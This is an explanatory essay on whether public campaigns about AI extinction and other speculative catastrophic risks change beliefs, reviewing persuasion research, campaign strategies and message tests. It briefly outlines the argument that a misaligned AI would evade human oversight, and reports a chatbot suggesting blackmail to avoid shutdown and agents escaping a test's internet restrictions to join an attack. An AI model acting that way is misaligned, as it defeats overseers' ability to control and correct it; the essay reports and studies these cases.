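# Do public campaigns change what people believe about speculative catastrophic risks?

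## What these campaigns try to change

A speculative catastrophic risk is a possible disaster of a kind that has never occurred, so any estimate of its probability rests on argument, models or expert judgement. "Speculative" describes the evidence and does not imply that the danger is unreal. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets a usable threshold for "catastrophic" at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Campaigners warn the public about such risks through advertising, news, film, online video, books and events. In 2025 and 2026, many have warned that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. It is an open question whether these campaigns lead people to understand and weigh the danger or only to notice it.

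Speculative catastrophic risks include AI takeover, in which a system more capable than people escapes their control, and nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere, dims the sun for years and causes harvests to fail. Another is a climate tipping point, where warming sets off a change that then feeds itself, as when thawing permafrost releases methane, which adds to the warming. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reviews all three, and the evidence differs a good deal between them. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, and climate scientists measure warming every year, so modellers have some data to work from. They still disagree about nuclear winter. One team cited in the review estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, while another expects much less soot and a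 milder outcome. Modellers have even less evidence about AI takeover, because nobody has yet built the kind of system whose behaviour is in dispute.

### Why these risks are hard to communicate

People tend to judge a danger by the examples that come to mind, and there are none for speculative catastrophes. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* cites this habit as one reason new types of risk are neglected. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that people usually judge risks by experience, emotion or imagination, and that extinction is too abstract and too vast for any of these to be much of a guide.

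Experience does not correct mistaken beliefs about these risks. A driver who brakes too late finds out, but Price (2024) observes in *Big bang, low bar* that novel risks do not allow learning by trial and error. A disaster with a 0.1% chance of happening each year would not occur in about 90 centuries out of 100, so a long period without one is almost no evidence of whether an optimist or a pessimist is right.

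Campaigns also try to change the probabilities people assign to these risks. People who work on AI often state theirs as "P(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for making this estimate. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem starts earlier, because analysts cannot even list the large-scale harms they would assign probabilities to.

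People disagree about what follows from this. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction by AI is so unlike anything in the past that nobody can infer its odds from previous events, and that the estimates lack the justification policymaking needs. Price accepts that the numbers are imprecise and contested, but argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before one can safely ignore it, so the burden of proof falls on those who would set the concern aside. The two positions are partly compatible, since one can distrust every published figure and still think the risk deserves attention.

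This dispute makes campaigns about AI extinction harder to judge than campaigns about smoking, which can move people's estimates of the risk towards a known figure. There is no agreed figure for AI extinction, so a rise in the public's estimate is not in itself an improvement, and it matters a great deal whether people have reasons for the number they give.

### The AI extinction argument and the campaigns built on it

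The argument starts from companies' attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all mental tasks. Its proponents say that nobody can reliably give such a system exactly the goals its makers intend. They argue that a system with somewhat different goals would have reason to treat human oversight as an obstacle, because people might switch it off or alter it, and that if it planned better than people did, it could probably get round them. The system would not need to be malicious to cause a catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the example of one that modifies the Earth's environment on a large scale and is indifferent to whether humans survive. Some sceptics doubt that such systems are coming soon, and others think engineers would probably correct them along the way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts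 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. In a survey of 2,778 AI authors that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad.

Campaigners have tried most of the available ways to bring this argument, or a similar one, to the public. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, began an advertising campaign for AI regulation in five American states, and could spend up to $8 million on it (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). It has also gathered prominent signatures for a statement on superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI*, the website of the campaign group ControlAI, describes work with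 video creators and journalists, tools for writing to one's representatives, and briefings for lawmakers. Campaigners have also used books and live events based on them.

### Five outcomes

When a campaigner says that a campaign "worked", the claim could refer to any of these:

1. *Attention:* people notice, remember, search for or mention the risk.
2. *Belief:* they change their answer about how likely or how serious it is.
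3. *Understanding:* they can say how the harm would come about and weigh reasons for and against, and they hold a view that fits those reasons and is fairly stable.
4. *Policy support:* they favour a law, a treaty or a ban.
5. *Action:* they write to a representative, give money, join something or vote differently.

A campaign can change people's attention, beliefs, understanding, policy support or actions, and one can change without the others. For example, a hypothetical viewer, Ruth, watches a twenty-minute sponsored video about superintelligence. A month later she might remember the video and have looked up the word, but still put the chance of extinction at zero. Only her attention would have changed. If she trusts the presenter, her estimate might rise from 1% to 10% without her understanding how a computer program would kill anyone. She might instead learn to set out the argument step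 by step, decide that it fails where it assumes engineers cannot correct the system, and stay at 1%. A campaigner who counts only converts would consider this a failure, though she may have learned more than anyone else in the audience. She might also come to support a new law only because the video reminded her how much she dislikes technology companies, or email her representative because the form takes one minute, and then think no more about it.

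Reducing extinction risk can seem a higher priority when people consider it alone than when they compare it with other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction on its own, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. A second American sample ranked eight issues against each other and placed extinction sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, notes that behaviour does not always follow from attitudes and also depends on social norms, emotion and how much control people have over what they do.

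An older model of persuasion, by the psychologist William McGuire, presents the outcomes more like a chain. As *An Automated Text Messaging Intervention to Reduce Substance Use Self-Stigma (Project RESTART)* summarises it for use in health messages, a person must attend to a message, comprehend it, evaluate it, agree with it and store it in memory. If half the audience dropped out at each of those five steps, about 3% would reach the end. But Ruth at 10% has agreed without comprehending much, which a theory of persuasion needs to explain.

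### Weighing arguments and following cues

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, two American social psychologists, developed the elaboration likelihood model in the late 1970s and 1980s, when their field had produced contradictory results. An expert speaker, for instance, sometimes increased persuasion, sometimes made no difference and sometimes reduced it. They use "elaboration" to mean careful thought about the information relevant to an issue. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, they assume that people want to hold correct attitudes but cannot scrutinise every message they meet. How much thought people give a message depends on their motivation (whether it matters to them) and ability (whether they can follow it and have the time and background).

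When people's motivation and ability to think about a message are both high, they take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. They examine the arguments, draw on what they already know and judge the message on its merits. When either is low, they take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials or likeability, the tone, or the sheer number of arguments. The two routes are ends of a continuum, and cues have less influence as people scrutinise the arguments more. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *Consequences of the Route to Persuasion*, predict that attitudes formed by the central route will last longer, resist counter-arguments better and be a better guide to behaviour. If they are right, a campaigner who uses an alarming tone and famous names to persuade people about extinction may lose them again within weeks.

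The best-known illustration is a 1981 experiment described in Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*. Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had 145 undergraduates listen to a speech in favour of compulsory final exams. Some were told the exams would start the next year, others in ten years. The speech made either strong or weak arguments and was attributed to either a Princeton professor or a local high-school student. Students who would face the exams themselves responded to the quality of the arguments and ignored the source, while those who would have left by then responded mainly to the source.

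Later evidence supports the central idea but suggests a weaker effect than textbooks describe. Simply Psychology reports that a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects by Christopher Carpenter found that strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones when people were thinking hard. A related classic finding, that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking, has replicated less consistently. In Many Labs 3, a large replication project, 2,365 participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but the expected difference between people who enjoy thinking more and those who enjoy it less did not reliably appear, according to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*. Petty and others then revised the procedure and found the difference. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) repeated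 the revised version with 1,219 people in nine places and found the effect again, but it was much smaller.

Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson reject the model's division of persuasion into two processes. They argue that a single process handles both easy and difficult information, and that early experiments seemed to show two because their "arguments" were long and their "cues" were short. Researchers also tend to reason in a circle, inferring that people thought hard from the same results that hard thinking is supposed to explain. Druckman adds that the model leaves out competition between messages, which matters here because critics usually answer warnings about AI before long.

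Petty and Cacioppo wrote about attitudes, by which they meant general evaluations of people, objects and issues. An extinction message such as "There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" is a claim about probability, so applying their model to it is reasonable but extends the model beyond attitudes. Petty and Cacioppo also allowed that careful thought can be biased. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports three experiments in which people's prior beliefs affected their evaluation of an argument more than its actual quality did.

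Most viewers of a video about superintelligence probably rely on cues such as who is speaking, since the subject seems remote and the reasoning is hard to check. Few people can assess a technical forecast, so trusting experts is often sensible. But when one expert puts the risk at 99% and another puts it at zero, viewers who go by the source will adopt the view of whichever expert they chose.

### How researchers look for a change

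In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see a message or to join a control group, which sees something unrelated or nothing. Both groups then answer the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics, prior worry and everything else, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce is the effect of the message.

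Coleman and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become society's top priority. To bring out how much more is at stake when the whole species could die, half of them first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median threshold to 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. Participants then rated, on a scale from −3 to +3, whether they would put resources into current social problems or into preventing extinction. The average was 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 in the other group.

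To say whether a gap of 0.10 is large, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of answers within a group. Here that was about 1.47 points:

$$d = \frac{0.64 - 0.54}{1.47} \approx 0.07$$

An effect of 0.07 SD would move a person from the middle of the control group to about the 53rd percentile, and this difference was small enough to be chance. An effect of 0.5 SD would move the same person to about the 69th. So the exercise shifted one opinion by half an SD and left a related one roughly unchanged, even though the first would seem to be a reason for the second. Reporting effects in SDs also obscures how widely answers vary. In one of the team's surveys, Americans' estimates of the chance of extinction this century had a median of only 5% but an SD of 26.7 percentage points, so a shift of 0.1 SD would be nearly 3 points.

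In a before-and-after study, the same people answer the same questions before and after a message, and there is no comparison group. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development goes on unimpeded. That figure partly reflects who chose to come, and it does not measure how much the event changed their views. Of those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while among self-described experts none raised it and 20% lowered it. Outside news is unlikely to have caused these changes during a single event, so the talk and discussion probably did move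 the newcomers' answers. Without a control group, Kestin and Soares cannot separate persuasion from people's tendency to give the answer they think the organisers want, and a survey taken at the end of the event cannot show whether anyone still held the new view a month later.

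## Attention first or argument first

The audience at the Harvard event had chosen to attend a discussion of AI and extinction, and most of the public never will. Campaigners disagree about how to warn everyone else. Some think they should reach as many people as possible, as often as possible, because most people have never encountered the issue. In their view, an advertisement at least shows that somebody cares, and the reasons can come later. Others think a message must include the reasoning, because people who hear only that AI might kill them are left with an unease they can't explain or act on. Most campaigners, including ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combine the two approaches. ControlAI leans towards reach, while MIRI, a nonprofit that did technical research on AI safety for about two decades before it turned to public warnings, has leaned towards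 argument.

### The case for reach

ControlAI has drawn far more views by paying established creators than through its own YouTube channel. The videos on its channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A single video it paid a creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of *SciShow*, Hank Green's YouTube science series, got 1.8 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, describes a "massive awareness gap with the public" and says creators are a big part of how people now get their information.

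In a summary of its work in 2025, ControlAI (2026) calls awareness at scale "the necessary first step for any meaningful action on superintelligence". Between December 2024 and January 2026, it worked on 14 videos with creators who together have over 20 million subscribers. Over 30,000 people used its online tools to send more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. Even if all of these people had come from the two videos above, fewer than one view in a hundred would have led anyone to write. That may be enough for ControlAI's purposes. Its website attributes the support of over 125 British lawmakers partly to the thousands of messages they have received, and lawmakers who receive many messages cannot easily tell which senders could explain the argument.

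ControlAI also wants the danger to become "common knowledge", by which it means that people know that others know about it. Someone who worries about AI may keep quiet if she thinks she is the only one, and speak up once she realises that millions have watched the same video. A long document that convinces a few thousand people separately does not have this effect.

The largest attempt so far to reach the public is Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition from autumn 2026 led by video creators who advertise more than 300 million combined subscribers. They ask people to sign a two-sentence statement that begins "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it" and calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The subscriber count overstates the audience, since many people follow several of these channels and subscribers don't watch every video. Even so, the audience could be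 far larger than any AI safety group has reached by itself.

This kind of attention is cheap. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* offers would-be creators and funders "an opportunity for attention arbitrage", on the grounds that each dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing. *Rethinking the Impact of AI Safety Videos* replies that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is for people to act.

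Ben Tappin, a researcher at the London School of Economics, makes a general argument for reach in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025). The effect of online content depends on how many people see it and how much it persuades each of them, and he points out that audience size varies far more than persuasiveness. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. An average message with a huge audience will therefore generally have more effect than a highly persuasive message with an average audience.

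The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, a YouTuber who covers AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from the same research paper. It went on to get 10 million views. It is hard to imagine a change to the script making the video more persuasive by a similar factor.

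Evidence on persuaders also fits Tappin's claim. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had members of the public discuss British policy questions by text with different kinds of persuader. They then measured how far participants' views had moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral. Untrained people hired online moved their partners by 4.7 points; elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3; and AI systems by about 13. The best persuaders were therefore less than three times as effective as the untrained people, a much smaller difference than the 200-fold gap between ControlAI's channel and one sponsored video.

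Reach also includes how often the same person encounters a message. Tom Cunningham argues in *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) that one campaign advertisement is a tiny share of the political communication a person encounters in a lifetime, so exposure as a whole could determine most of what people think even if each advertisement has almost no measurable effect. Several large American health projects, including heart-disease programmes in Stanford and Minnesota, had inconsistent results, and Robert Hornik suggests in *Exposure* (2002) that their messages may not have reached people often enough.

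The claim that repetition changes beliefs is difficult to test, and its supporters can answer any disappointing result by asking for more exposure. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion* that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. They also concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of participants to detect whether the effects of several exposures to partisan media add up. More exposure does not always help. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. With repetition, people well disposed towards scientific authority found the messages easier to follow and became more supportive of action, while people ill disposed towards it found them more tiring and harder to understand, and became less supportive.

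### How reach, effect and durability combine

Matthew Goldberg and Abel Gustafson, who study and advise on communication campaigns, think organisations face a trade-off between reach and effect. Advertising reaches millions of people but barely changes each of them, while deep conversations and personal experience can have large, lasting effects but are hard to provide to many people. In *Three Overlooked Factors in Communication Strategy* (2023), they add that most organisations test only a message's immediate effect, so they cannot tell which messages people will still believe later.

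These considerations fit into one sum:

$$\text{total lasting change} = N \times \Delta \times r$$

Here $N$ is the number of people reached, $\Delta$ is the average change per person right after the message, and $r$ is the share of that change that remains later. Suppose a campaigner wants to raise people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, and can afford either a short advertisement or a long video that explains the whole argument. The numbers in this table are invented.

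| | Advertisement | Long video |
|---|---|---|
| People reached ($N$) | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Average change in estimate ($\Delta$) | 0.1 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| Share remaining after a month ($r$) | 10% | 50% |
| Total lasting change | 100,000 | 150,000 |

Each unit in the bottom row is a change of one percentage point in one person's estimate. The video's total is 50% higher than the advertisement's, although it reaches a hundredth of the audience, because each viewer moves 30 times as far and keeps five times as much of the change. Both assumptions are generous. If the video moved people only three times as far as the advertisement, which is roughly the gap between the best and worst persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, its total would fall to 15,000, far below the advertisement's. But if the advertisement's effect disappeared within a month,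 its total would be zero however many people had seen it.

The sum treats small changes in many people as equivalent to large changes in a few. The advertisement's 100,000 points could come from 10 million people each becoming a hundredth of a percentage point more worried, which nobody would notice. It could also come from 2,000 people each becoming 50 points more worried, and some of them might change careers or run for office. A campaigner who needs a majority in a close referendum should focus on different people from one who needs a few dozen committed legislators. The sum also counts a change in belief equally whether the person followed the argument or trusted the presenter.

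Hank Green took ControlAI's sponsorship for *SciShow*, but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wants his viewers to hear a variety of views. A viewer who goes by the presenter's opinion may end up less worried than ControlAI hoped. The newspaper also notes that videos backed by AI safety groups do not always discuss the direst forecasts, and some are about how fast AI is improving or about odd behaviour in existing systems. The view counts therefore include many people who never heard the extinction argument. *What if AI just keeps getting smarter*, which Rational Animations made with ControlAI, does present it. The video goes from today's chatbots to an AI far smarter than all of humanity combined, and argues that such a system would pose a significant risk of extinction.

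### The case for carrying the argument

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI explained why it puts argument first. It wanted the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems. Legislators normally compromise, and MIRI expected any compromise on this subject to be too weak to keep people alive. It thought governments would pass strong enough laws only "if policymakers actually get it", meaning that they understand that building smarter-than-human AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including their own children. A politician who knows only that voters are nervous has no particular reason to prefer a shutdown to a weaker measure such as a labelling rule.

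People had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and save its credibility for later. It refused, writing that "nothing but the full unvarnished message will motivate the action that is required". It wanted to reach the general public, mostly with introductory material, but also valued technically minded readers. It described them as its most deeply persuaded supporters and the least likely to be swayed by a charismatic opposing campaign. Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model similarly predicts that people who have thought an argument through are harder to sway.

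MIRI divided its output into "wave" content, such as news interviews and social media posts, and "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years. It imagined somebody hearing about the risk on a talk show, looking up a book to learn more, becoming informed and concerned, and then following MIRI on social media, where they would see regular reminders. In this cycle, attention comes before argument for the audience, as it does for ControlAI. But MIRI decided to build the rock content first, so that the full case would be available to anyone who became curious.

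The best-known piece of rock content is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025 with a long online supplement. The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and their interviews got millions of views. MIRI (2025) wrote afterwards that its goal was "not media coverage, but a world in which people understand the basic situation" and respond adequately. It cited as signs of progress mentions of rogue superintelligence in mainstream coverage, its staff's impression that strangers and friends were taking the issue more seriously, and reports from members of Congress that the book had affected their thinking. People who promote a book are poorly placed to judge its effects from their own conversations, and MIRI acknowledged that it was too early to assess them confidently. It planned to hire someone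 to measure which arguments and formats work.

By then MIRI was moving towards ControlAI's methods. Its staff had noticed that people were more receptive when they heard about the problem through channels they already trusted, so for 2026 it planned to make less new material and help other people warn their own audiences. In March 2026 MIRI (2026) urged its supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend of *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI risk, so that more cinemas would show it and for longer. About a week later it published *The AI Doc Your Questions Answered* (MIRI, 2026) for people who had seen the film. It explained ideas such as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself more capable without human help. On the book's first anniversary that September, its authors gave away 1,000 electronic copies, announced in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*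 (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026).

A team at the careers charity 80,000 Hours reached a similar view in a different way. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports that the team's first long video, about a scenario for the arrival of superintelligence, had received 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of viewing by December 2025. That is a little over nine minutes per view, so a long video can sometimes reach a huge audience and hold its attention for several minutes. After the video passed 10 million views, 80,000 Hours explained that the team still felt it had been "circling around the central message we wanted to share". The team decided to make a video that went through at least one whole argument for worrying about a loss of control over AI. It did not know whether the earlier videos had changed anyone's mind. Answering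 a reader of the retrospective, the team admitted that it had no final measure of success and called this its biggest open question.

The best experimental support for including more reasoning comes from the same work that showed how little persuaders differ. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that AI systems beat the debaters by supplying more information. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words and made it wait about as long as a human needs to type, its advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching disappeared. If information persuades people, a film without any loses most of its potential effect.

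This result is difficult to apply to campaigns for two reasons. The participants were paid to hold a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, while people who see an advertisement before a film have not agreed to one. The result also shows that more information persuades people, but not that they weigh or understand it, because the sheer number of factual claims may itself have persuaded them.

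A full argument also gives people more to disagree with. One reader who replied to MIRI's strategy had evidently followed its case closely, and summarized it in four steps before rejecting it. He complained that MIRI relied on analogies and made few predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. He put the chance of extinction below 20%, and attributed estimates of 80% or more to several people at MIRI. Someone who wants the public to understand the risk could count this reply as a success, but someone who wants a worldwide shutdown probably could not.

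### The dispute over "Do not accept"

In November 2026 MIRI launched a campaign with the agency Don't Panic that relied much more on emotion. It presented the race to build superintelligence as a contract the public never agreed to. The campaign included a film that MIRI intended to show in cinemas, planned outdoor advertising in New York, and a website where people could add their names. MIRI's chief executive said it had made the campaign "so people can see what they're being signed up for, and say no".

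Writing on LessWrong, an online forum used by many people who worry about AI risk, rcc (2026) welcomed the spending in *rcc's Shortform* but doubted that the film would convince anyone new to the subject. According to rcc, MIRI asserted in the film that artificial superintelligence threatens everything we love, without explaining why. Neither the film nor the website defined superintelligence, and some viewers might even think of President Trump, whose administration has adopted "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general.

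rcc had no objection to emotion as such, and clarified this after the first reply. An emotional appeal normally shows people something that is happening, makes them feel bad about it, and then asks them to do something that would stop it. In this case the feelings attach to human extinction, which nearly everyone already thinks is bad, and the request is to oppose superintelligence. Nothing in the film connects the two, so the emotion is spent on a point that needed no support. A viewer would have to visit the website to find the connection, and rcc doubted that many would. If an advertisement announced that scientists were trying to kill you, rcc asked, would you go to a website to find out why?

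*Do not accept*, the campaign's website, does contain much of what the film leaves out. MIRI organises it around five terms that the public has supposedly accepted:

1. AI systems are already escaping their makers' control.
2. The companies do not understand how the systems work.
3. The companies keep breaking their safety commitments.
4. "This will very likely kill everyone."
5. Nobody can stop, because someone else might build it first.

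MIRI gives evidence under each one, with links to 19 sources in all. For loss of control, it cites an incident in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to keep them off the internet. For broken commitments, it lists ten cases, starting with Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause development it could not make safe, which the company dropped in 2026. To counter the idea that nobody can stop, it cites nuclear treaties between rivals and the fact that advanced chip-making depends on very few firms.

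A visitor who reads all this will have better reasons to distrust AI companies than the film could give. It is less clear that the site provides the explanation rcc found missing. None of the five terms mentions superintelligence. To support the claim that AI will very likely kill everyone, MIRI leads with a one-sentence statement on extinction risk signed by more than 700 researchers and public figures, including the heads of the leading AI companies. A busy person can reasonably take the statement into account, but citing it is an appeal to authority at the step rcc wanted explained.

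Caleb Biddulph, one of two people who defended the film, thought viewers could fill in what it left out, because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know from *The Terminator* and similar stories what it would mean for AI to turn on humanity. He added that the field has many introductions for people who enjoy intellectual arguments, but that "many people respond better when you start with an emotional appeal" and get to the arguments later. rcc answered that the average person's idea of AI comes from bad customer-service chatbots and jokes about their mistakes, so the Terminator seems very remote.

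Seth Herd went further and wrote that "any advertising is better than none". He argued that people in modern societies show they care about an issue by advertising, so having no advertisements about AI risk suggests that hardly anybody cares. He also thought a bare reminder would mean something to many viewers, because the basic worry is intuitive: companies are trying to build something smarter than people, and it does not always do what they want. Most informed people had heard about the Hugging Face attack, even if they could not judge how serious it was.

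Herd's first point could hold even if the film persuades no one directly, so it is harder to refute than Biddulph's. But it does depend on viewers reading the advertisement as a sign of wide concern, and they might instead take it for a stunt or a trailer. Herd concedes something to rcc in his second point, because a reminder only works on people who already know the argument in some form, and rcc's complaint was about people who don't.

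All three know the subject well and were guessing how a stranger to it would react. Film-makers have the same trouble. The maker of *Writing Doom*, an earlier film about AI, writes in *Seat at the Table* that it is always hard to tell how a film affects people who know little about AI, and relies on anecdotes from viewers.

### Where the two views part

Nearly everyone in this argument wants the public both to notice the danger and to understand it. They disagree about what happens to people who see a given message, and evidence could in principle settle most of that:

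- How much further does a message with reasons in it move people than one without? If the answer is two or three times, a campaigner should nearly always buy the larger audience. At 50 times, the long video wins in most realistic cases.
- How much of the change remains after a few weeks, and is the share larger for people who heard the reasons? Measurements of decay matter here as much as measurements of immediate effect.
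- Do people who notice the issue go on to look for the argument? Attention-first campaigners need only a few of them to. In the invented example above, if 1% of the people who saw the advertisement then watched the long video, they would match its whole original audience. If almost none did, "reasons can follow" would be true and of no use.
- Do repeated exposures add up, or do people stop listening? Cunningham and Hornik give grounds for thinking that they add up, and the climate study suggests that the answer differs with people's trust in science.
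- Does alarm without an explanation do any harm? Herd assumes that the worst an advertisement can do is nothing. The maker of *Writing Doom* has come to think that AI stories, including that one, tend to be gloomy enough to demotivate people, and is now trying to write a film that makes prevention look appealing.

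## The case for leading with jobs, children and other present harms

ControlAI and MIRI disagree about how much explanation a warning needs, but both want the public to hear that AI could kill everyone. Other campaigners think campaigns should open instead with harms that people can already see or easily picture, such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children, and use the resulting pressure to win laws that also make a catastrophe less likely.

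Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the fullest case for leading with present harms. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. All four accept that AI could cause human extinction, but they complain that three years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement, that few people search online for "AI extinction", and that people rank AI below problems such as war and unemployment. Few subjects produce a mass movement within three years, so the absence of one is weak evidence that the message failed. Trippenbach and colleagues also use psychology to argue that the message was bound to fail.

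### Death, growth and the self

They call their use of psychology "inferential", because no experiment has shown these effects in messages about AI. Their case depends on whether findings about other subjects apply to AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues first argue that a line like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention and then lead most of them to dismiss it. They draw on terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and people protect themselves by defending their self-esteem and the world view they already hold. Some of the studies they cite are about conversations with cancer patients or consumers' reactions to brands, and neither is much like hearing that a new technology might kill everyone. *Is fear productive when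 communicating AI x-risk*, an experiment with 1,200 Americans, also provides some evidence against the prediction, since a fearful message raised perceived risk the most. But the prediction may hold up better outside an experiment, where people can scroll past the message.

The evidence that people underestimate exponential growth is much stronger. Experimenters have found this bias since the 1970s, even in highly educated people who know about it. Suppose an AI system's score on some measure doubles every six months. It rises from 1 to 4 in the first year. Someone who extends that gain in a straight line expects 16 after five years, but the true figure is 1,024. A person who makes this mistake will probably think superintelligence is further away than the trend implies. She can still believe it would be dangerous, because the argument that a system with the wrong goals is dangerous does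 not depend on when it is built. The bias is therefore a good reason to explain the timing carefully, but a weaker reason to avoid discussing extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues also cite the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Someone who has considered whether the word "stubborn" describes her is more likely to recall the word later. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this from memory to engagement, and argue that an AI takeover is too remote from people's lives to feel real. A parent may well forget a paragraph about swarms of nanomachines sooner than a story about a teenager and a chatbot. But people don't necessarily believe what they remember best. Campaigners can also make extinction personal. MIRI wanted legislators to realise that their own children would die. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves count *The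 Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success, and attribute this to living memories of the Second World War.

In the LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder gives a simpler reason for leading with present harms. The founder argues that stories that move people to act usually have someone to rescue, and that a story in which everyone dies leaves people feeling powerless. This could be true even if the story also convinces them that the danger is real.

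### Choosing the best and worst of four

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The messages were of similar length, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

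This method is called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. Researchers use it because people who rate messages one at a time often give high marks to nearly all of them. Suppose Maya sees one message each about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Four messages make six pairs, and her two choices settle five of them: jobs beats the other three, and children and weapons both beat extinction. Only the order of children and weapons remains unknown. After many such choices, researchers can give each message a score:

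$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as best} - \text{times chosen as worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Here are some invented results for 100 people who all saw the same four messages.

| Message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +0.35 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −0.10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

A score of zero means people chose a message as best and as worst equally often. Analysts often fit a statistical model to the choices instead of using this simple count, but the idea is the same.

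In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest on average, messages about children also did very well, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

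Present harms did not always rank above speculative ones. Inequality, which people already live with, did worse than weapons of mass destruction. Each theme's average also depends on only three messages. The mental health average rises to zero without one message, in which a speaker says that an AI therapist made them doubt what was real. One badly worded message could have lowered the extinction theme's average too.

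Best-worst scores only compare messages with one another. The four scores in the table add up to zero, as they always do when every message appears equally often, so one message has to come last even if all four are good. If the jobs message would lead 40 people in 100 to sign a petition and the extinction message would lead 35, respondents could make exactly the same choices as they would if the figures were 2 and 1, but the difference would matter a great deal to a campaigner.

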